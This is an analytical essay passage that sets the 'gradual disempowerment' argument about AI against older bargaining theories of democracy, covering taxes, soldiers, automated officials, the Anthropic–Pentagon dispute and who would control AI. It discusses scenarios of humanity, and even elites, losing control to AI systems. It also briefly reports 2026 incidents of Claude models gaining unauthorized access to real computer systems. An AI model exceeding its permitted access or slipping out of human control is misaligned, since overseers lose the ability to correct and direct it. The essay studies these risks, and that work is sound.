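Prussia, the early leader in mass schooling, fits this account. Frederick II approved plans for rural schools in 1754, before the Seven Years' War but after a series of peasant revolts. He wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder, but not so much that they would run off to the cities to become clerks.

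These schools were a way of getting obedience without conceding anything for it, so the citation doesn't support the argument even if obedience counts as something the state needs from its people. The people of a rebel province had leverage because they were dangerous, and the schools were supposed to take that leverage away from the next generation.

Paglayan doesn't think this explains all schooling. The industrial explanation has better support in East Asia in the 1950s, so Kulveit and colleagues' examples of South Korea and Taiwan hold up better than their general claim. The United States is another exception. As Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out, almost all white men there could already vote by the 1830s, when the common school movement began. Paglayan's findings do support a different part of the argument, that states use their influence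 over culture to make people demand less, which AI could do more cheaply than schools.

### Earlier versions of the argument

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about why democracies arise and survive, traces the central idea of the gradual disempowerment argument to at least 2016. That year, Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk suggested that elites who needed neither workers nor soldiers might come to see democracy as a relic.

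*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) gives a fuller version, applying Boix's theory of democratization to AI. Under full automation, the owners of capital would receive all income from production, so they would have more to lose if poor voters won elections. But digital assets are easy to move abroad, which would limit that loss.

Imposing a dictatorship would probably become easier. Boix mentions the possibility of a fully robotic police force but gives more weight to information. A dictator seldom knows who supports him, because people hide their opinions. If he can find the few organizers of a protest, he can arrest them instead of attacking a crowd, which takes less effort and angers fewer people. By 2017 China's surveillance network had 176 million cameras. Boix still expected rich democracies to survive, because none of the 69 democratic breakdowns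 between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel was less hopeful in an essay published the same year. He started from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters, because a factory is harder to divide among the poor than a large estate. It also gave them more to fear from revolt, because workers crowded into cities can organize more easily than scattered peasants. Automation would reverse both effects. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force, machines could put down protests, and a population living on welfare might demand far more redistribution than workers ever did. Garfinkel pictured modern democracy as belonging to the period between industrialization and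 automation.

He also pointed out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted roughly as long before it died out. This history is a reason not to take democracy for granted, but we can infer little from it about when or why democracy might end. As one reader replied, nobody has counted how many trends of that length later reversed and how many continued.

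*Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which Garfinkel then wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe, argues that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves, because those that compete badly lose out to others. In the paper's words, "what is effective becomes mandatory". A useful invention can therefore make people worse off. Suppose a state that shares power with its people has a strength of 100 and a rival that doesn't has a strength of 80. A new technology adds 10 to the first and 60 to the second. The first state now has a strength of 110, but its rival has 140, so it may have to stop sharing power to survive.

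MacInnes and colleagues use the shift from bronze to iron as their historical example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. The example closely resembles Andreski's theory of military participation, but MacInnes and colleagues add that each state is under pressure to copy its rivals.

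The evidence on that pressure is mixed. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past 200 years, countries adopted new technology faster when a few large states were less dominant and competition was therefore stronger. That suggests governments would find it hard to hold back from adopting AI. But *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivals drive rulers to extract more resources, since leaders try to maximize them whether or not they face outside competition. If so, an agreement between states to slow down would protect citizens less than MacInnes and colleagues' theory implies.

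Von Knebel extends the competitive argument to the advantages that have helped democracies survive. By one estimate, becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. Democracies have also won most of their wars, though perhaps because they choose them carefully. And they have handled information better than dictatorships such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it. Von Knebel thinks this last advantage is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process information on a scale it could not manage before. A democracy could then fall behind its rivals even if its citizens had lost none of their leverage.

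The historical half of this review is much better supported than the half about AI, which rests on forecasts. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, because people can also resist without guns, as strikers in Berlin did in 1920 when they defeated a coup by refusing to work.

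Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues but not Boix, Garfinkel's essay, or Acemoglu and Robinson. Readers who come to the subject through their paper may therefore overestimate how much of its argument is new.

### Losing taxes and soldiers together

Most older theories deal with one kind of dependence at a time. Rentier state theory concerns taxes, and Andreski wrote about soldiers. The gradual disempowerment argument considers a state that needs neither, but this part of it is not new. The Gulf monarchies came close to being such states decades ago, when oil replaced taxes and British and American protection replaced much of the need for a large army. Drutman and Mounk, and later Garfinkel, then applied the combination to automation.

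The algebra of bargaining also suggests that the two losses are unequal. Suppose people pay taxes worth 100 to the ruler and could do damage worth 100 by revolting. If force is 60 per cent effective and costs 20, they can extract concessions worth up to 60 in return for their taxes and up to 60 for keeping the peace. A new source of revenue that costs 10 to run reduces the concessions they can get for their taxes to 10, but leaves those for keeping the peace at 60. Automated police and surveillance that are 95 per cent effective and cost 2 reduce both to 7.

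On these numbers, cheap coercion does more damage than new revenue, although much of the public discussion is about taxes and jobs. The example assumes that a government can collect nearly as much by force as by consent. That is plausible for money in a bank account but much less so for skilled work, which people can easily do badly on purpose. AI would go beyond what has happened in the Gulf by ending the need for anybody's work, including that of the foreigners who now do most of it there.

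### Officials who could refuse

Bargaining theories usually treat the ruler as a single person who spends resources on coercion. Tilly and Levi wrote about rulers' agents, but in both accounts a ruler who got rid of one set of agents needed another, as the sultans of Egypt needed their mamluks.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a government that may need no human agents at all, including clerks and judges as well as soldiers. Officials can matter a great deal even in an old democracy. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following August. An automated justice department might have carried out the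 order immediately, with no resignations to cause an outcry.

This point adds to the older theories, and it also applies to established democracies, where taxes and military service explain rather little about why people keep their rights. But it depends on how people design the machines. A legislature could require automated police and officials to refuse unlawful orders. Such a rule might work better than human conscience, since a ruler couldn't get around one official's refusal by finding another who would obey. But whoever controlled the software could remove the rule, so citizens would need some way to check what the software did.

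### Do the losses feed one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. If people lost their influence over the economy, they therefore might not be able to use the state to get it back, or rely on public opinion to restrain the economy and the state. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their growing income to win favourable laws and make people more comfortable with being replaced, which would increase their income further.

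Links of this kind are familiar. Marxists have long argued that those who own the economy also shape politics and ideas, and Boix had already warned about campaign money. Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture, which has no counterpart in theories of taxation and war. They argue that ideas have always needed human followers, so ideas that badly damaged their followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems could create and spread ideas on their own, a harmful doctrine could persist even after its followers died out.

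It is much less clear how strong the feedback would be. Suppose that for each unit of economic influence people lose, they also lose a units of political influence, and that each unit of political influence lost costs them another b units of economic influence. An initial economic loss of 1 then grows to

1/(1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, the total loss is 1.33, which is worse than 1 but not a collapse. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3. Once ab reaches 1, the loss has no limit. Kulveit and colleagues describe many such links but don't estimate their strength.

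The feedback could also work in the other direction. If elections lead politicians to help people who lose their jobs or income, as Boix expects, *a* would be negative. Boix and Kulveit and colleagues disagree mainly about whether elections would still have that effect when voters had little else to bargain with.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay presented as very rough notes, accepts the point about culture but doubts that it would lead to disaster. It argues that even if AI produced most books, films and advice, people would still choose what to consume, and would copy those who were visibly doing well. Jan Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but still influence what some very rich Americans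 think. The example shows that influence doesn't always follow wealth, but not that people would come to want something that destroyed them.

### Could the loss be permanent, even for elites?

In the older theories, rulers who stop needing their people may well need them again, as Saudi Arabia's rulers did when oil prices fell. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could make rulers' independence from their people permanent. A state whose machines did the work, defended the territory and repaired one another would never need its people again.

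That conclusion is new, but it requires much more than a state living on AI income. The automation would have to be nearly complete, and no later ruler could want to share power for reasons of conscience, rivalry or religion. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people would lose the means to correct course before they understood what was happening. The critical essay argues instead that the slow pace would give people years to study the problem, and AI to help them solve it, whereas a sudden seizure of power might leave no time.

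But slow declines can be hard to stop. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and others which found that democracies that had begun to slide towards autocracy avoided breakdown only about a fifth of the time. Many democracies that broke down later recovered, as Argentina's did in 1983. However, their rulers still needed workers and soldiers, so these cases give little reason to expect recovery if AI removes that need.

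The argument's boldest claim is that nobody would be in control, not even presidents or the heads of AI companies. Bargaining theories have no equivalent, because in them a failed bargain leaves the ruler stronger. The critical essay's author finds this claim hard to believe if AI systems do what their owners want, because only a few dozen people would need to agree to avoid a disaster that threatened all of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. The author guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't share human aims.

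Kulveit answered that the people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they direct it. For example, British officials have collected customs in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had considerable say in these taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say in them. Kulveit expects AI systems to serve the interests of institutions similarly, with human leaders approving what the systems propose.

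Another reader objected that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. Other people also gained the power these kings lost. The example shows how a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not how everyone could gradually lose power at once. Of the paper's additions, the idea that elites could lose control is the newest and has the least evidence.

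### Too vague to test?

The critical essay describes gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at two known dangers, concentrated power and badly designed AI, rather than a separate danger. It also criticizes the paper as too abstract. It calls for specific examples of profitable but harmful actions, such as no longer growing food, so that readers can judge how strong the incentives are.

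But the same essay grants that one mechanism is new even if a small elite ends up in control. Most accounts of concentrated power involve somebody trying to seize it. In this one, losses in economic, political and cultural systems reinforce one another while everyone follows ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues say they are generalizing earlier work that studied these systems separately.

Combining known mechanisms is worthwhile if it leads to conclusions that people would miss by studying each one alone. The objection to relying on redistribution is one clear example, since it comes from combining the economics of lost wages with rentier state theory.

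The argument is hard to test because many outcomes fit it. Elections could continue and living standards could rise while people lost influence, so neither would count against it. The paper gives no dates, so a supporter could always say that the decline had yet to begin. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, including AI's share of national income, the complexity of laws, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Only the last comes close to measuring the loss of influence they fear, because laws can become more complex for many reasons and a government could use AI extensively to do what voters asked.

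A fairer test would compare countries as they automate. Suppose several democracies came to get most of their revenue from AI and to rely on machines for most policing and administration. If their policies still followed public opinion as closely as before twenty years later, even when this cost AI companies a lot of money, that would be strong evidence against the argument about states. Such evidence would come sooner if voters who lost their jobs repeatedly won back income and legal protection through elections, because the feedback would then be working as Boix expects.

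If the argument is right, governments will first need their people less and then listen to them less. If governments stop listening while they still depend on their people's work, something else must be the cause. By one count von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI had replaced very few workers, soldiers or officials in any of them.

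## Would political voice pass to the owners of AI, or be lost by everyone?

A government that no longer needed its people's work or taxes would still need income, software and security, and somebody would have to supply them. Bargaining theories predict that influence goes to whoever holds what the state needs and can refuse to provide it. If AI replaced workers, taxpayers and soldiers, most people would lose influence, but those who controlled the AI should gain it. There are four main possibilities for who that would be:

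| Who controls AI | Closest historical likeness | Who could refuse to supply the state | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners who can move it | The merchants of Holland | The owners | The owners, but less if they compete |
| The state, or a ruler who can seize it | Oil states after nationalization | The people who run and guard the systems | The ruler and those people |
| Most citizens, who each own a share | Sweden's landowning farmers | Citizens, if they can act together | Citizens, or whoever votes their shares |
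| AI systems, which in practice decide what to supply | Egypt's mamluks, very loosely | The systems | Possibly no person |

Holland's merchants often held office, but AI owners with the leverage that Bates and Lien describe could have similar influence without holding office. Liberal political theorists tend to assume that private property has no effect on political power. Claassen says in *Property and Political Power* (2021) that this separation is seriously eroded today. If bargaining theories are right, property that the state depended on always affected political power.

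A ruler who owned the AI would depend only on the engineers and guards who kept it running, until AI replaced them too.

Several plans for sharing AI income would spread ownership widely. Each citizen would then own something the state needs but have little power to withhold it, because one shareholder among 100 million can't put pressure on a government by selling. Swedish farmers had their own estate in parliament, where they could refuse demands as a group, and shareholders would need a similar way to act together. Many savers today own shares through index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes, so wide ownership might give fund managers more influence than savers.

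The theory is hard to apply to the last case. Taken literally, it predicts that the state would make concessions to the AI systems, which makes sense only if the systems have aims of their own, as the mamluks did. If they have none, the government might adapt to whatever they supplied without bargaining with anyone.

Only shared ownership gives most people anything to bargain with. In the other cases, they would have to rely on their votes, the threat of unrest, or rivalry among owners who wanted public support.

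### How easily could owners move AI?

Data centres and their power supply stay where they are built, so an owner's bargaining power is greatest before construction. Suppose a data centre would bring in 3 billion dollars a year after running costs, and its owner needs 2 billion of that to recover construction costs and make a normal profit. Before construction, a government can ask for at most 1 billion a year in tax, because otherwise the owner will build elsewhere. Once the centre is running, the owner is better off keeping it open than closing it as long as the tax is below 3 billion. The economist Raymond Vernon called this loss of bargaining power the obsolescing bargain, and Western oil companies experienced it when governments took over their wells in the 1970s.

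Unlike an oil field, a data centre relies on chips that become outdated within several years, and an owner who feels cheated can stop replacing them. A government that seized the building would have an asset that lost value quickly unless it could buy new chips itself.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are much easier to move. They fit on a few hard drives, and a company could send a copy abroad within hours. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can copy AI systems for the cost of computing power and deploy them anywhere in the world. But the copies need chips and electricity wherever they run.

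The owner of an AI model can also lose leverage if someone copies it. A merchant could put his gold beyond the king's reach by moving it abroad, but a company that sends its model's weights abroad may leave behind a copy that the government can take. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta could then no longer withhold the model from anyone. A copied model falls behind newer ones, though, so the people able to build its successor would keep some leverage.

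Profits are even easier to move, as Apple's arrangements in Ireland showed. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that large corporations cross borders easily, while law enforcement is split among many small bodies, each confined to its own territory. This helps owners avoid tax, but it doesn't protect their machines from seizure. Avoiding tax might even make seizure more tempting, because a government that collects little tax from a company loses little by driving it away.

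The chip supply restricts both owners and governments. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, TSMC makes the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike a wool merchant, an American AI company that moved abroad to escape a tax might need Washington's permission to buy more chips.

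A government that seizes one company in such a supply chain doesn't gain control of the rest. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, partly because it feared that the owner would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished many of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

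Competition may limit owners' political influence more than the risk of seizure does. If a rival could provide the same services at a slightly higher price, a government would make concessions worth no more than the price difference to keep its current supplier. Similarly, a prince with his own mine would concede little to his taxpayers.

### What could AI companies refuse in 2026?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon now insisted that its AI suppliers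 accept "any lawful use". Amodei refused on 26 February.

Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act. According to the German broadcaster DW, this Cold War law lets the president control domestic industry in the name of national defence. In bargaining terms, the Pentagon would be turning to a substitute if it removed Claude, and using force if it invoked the act. Amodei objected that the government was calling Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it.

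Anthropic made little use of its power to withhold. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and promised to help with a smooth transition. The Pentagon applied the label in March. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts and left most customers unaffected.

The courts then disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling 2–1 on a designation under a different rule, let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. The majority said the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks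 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

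So the company could refuse the terms and stay in business, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. Its refusal concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses of AI that could most weaken ordinary people's ability to resist a government. An owner with bargaining power could therefore protect people who have none, but only if the government can't replace that owner the way China's government replaced General Xu in 1989.

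The other dealing concerned codebreaking. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they did not announce a pause.

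Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main codebreaking agency. The report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei (2026) confirms the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

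If the companies did stop, they did so without any publicly known legal order. They may have agreed with the NSA, in which case the episode is little evidence of who would win if they disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. But the government also had ways to put pressure on the companies. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

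The government also depended on the companies, because it learned of the weaknesses from them. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding, along with security clearances for people who do this research. Such a rule would make the government less reliant on the companies' goodwill.

Enforcement might be hard. In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software, but eventually failed. Supporters of one program, PGP, published its source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. But today's most capable AI needs large data centres as well as software, and a government can find data centres.

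The government had the stronger position in both dealings, but most of its tax revenue still came from American workers, so a quarrel with an AI company put little of that revenue at risk. The same quarrel would be riskier for a government that got half its revenue from five such firms.

### Could the owners lose control too?

The owners of AI might not stay powerful even if no government could threaten them. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people who expect to live off AI with the landed aristocrats of the eighteenth century. The aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries.

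Millidge thinks landowners lost ground partly because factories and railways replaced farmland as the most valuable property. Much of the growth went to new firms, and it was hard to own a share of them in advance. Landlords also knew too little about industry to capture its profits. A landlord who knew what a field yielded could set the rent to take nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on. But he couldn't tell what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill's owner kept much of the gain.

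Growth then dilutes the original fortunes. Suppose an economy doubles in each round, with half of the growth going to existing owners and half to new ones. The original owners' share falls from 100 to 75 per cent after one round and to about 32 per cent after four. If existing owners get 99 per cent of the growth, the original share takes about 138 rounds to halve. Millidge is right that any growth going to new owners eventually dilutes the old ones, but if that portion is small, the dilution may take too long to matter.

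The comparison also shows a transfer of power from some people to others. Everyone would lose only if AI systems kept the gains for themselves. Veitch notes that AI systems have no legal personality, but describes AI agents on blockchains (shared digital ledgers that no single institution controls) that can manage money and computing power on their own. Millidge admits that companies have little reason to build agents that serve nobody, but expects such agents to arise from mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

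One reader replied that if AI reliably served its owners, it would be as if many industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats. Another pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still rich on average. Others objected that this average counts only the families that survived revolution and land reform.

Some writers expect AI to entrench existing owners. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes the argument that once AI does all work, including founding companies, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will become permanent. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes how wealth passes increasingly to heirs rather than entrepreneurs while large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. Industrialists had skills that landowners lacked. If anyone with money can buy such skills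 from an AI company, people with inherited wealth may do better than the landowners did.

Owners could keep their wealth and still lose control. Shareholders already have limited power over managers, who know far more about the business. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They also expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to those that don't. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The trades cost the firm more than 400 million dollars, and new investors soon owned most of the company.

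In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These cases show that owners can lose control of particular actions, but that is far from losing the power to decide what a company supplies.

An AI owner would lose his leverage over the state before he lost legal title to his systems. To bargain, he must be able to order the systems to stop supplying the government, and to survive the result. If nobody in the company understood the systems well enough to replace them, stopping them would ruin him, so the government would have no reason to believe his threat to do it.

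Veitch goes further, arguing that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account, because the threat of punishment doesn't affect it. But people and companies still run the data centres these systems depend on, and in 2026 an American agency apparently got three companies to halt a line of research by asking them to.

Property law and state force could also protect owners from their own systems, since courts can order a company to hand over its machines and police can cut off the power. One of Millidge's readers thought that armies and police exist to defend the existing system and would build most of the really dangerous AI. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so powerful and yet remain subject to the property laws of 2025.

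Those laws have sometimes protected owners even from governments. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills. Owners in Russia had less protection. The authorities arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003. They then broke up his company, Yukos, over tax claims, and a state firm acquired most of its assets.

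Owners with their own armed force have not always kept their power either. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private British firm, had more than 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. But its directors and many of its shareholders lived in Britain, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and transferred its government of India to the Crown in 1858. Neither the company nor the Crown gave most Indians any say in how they were governed.

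The steelmakers whose mills Truman seized got them back because the president and his officials obeyed the court. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, a court's order would matter only if the people controlling them chose to obey it. A company that had built the machines and could still change their software might then defend its property without a judge's help, and a president who had taken control of them might disregard the court.
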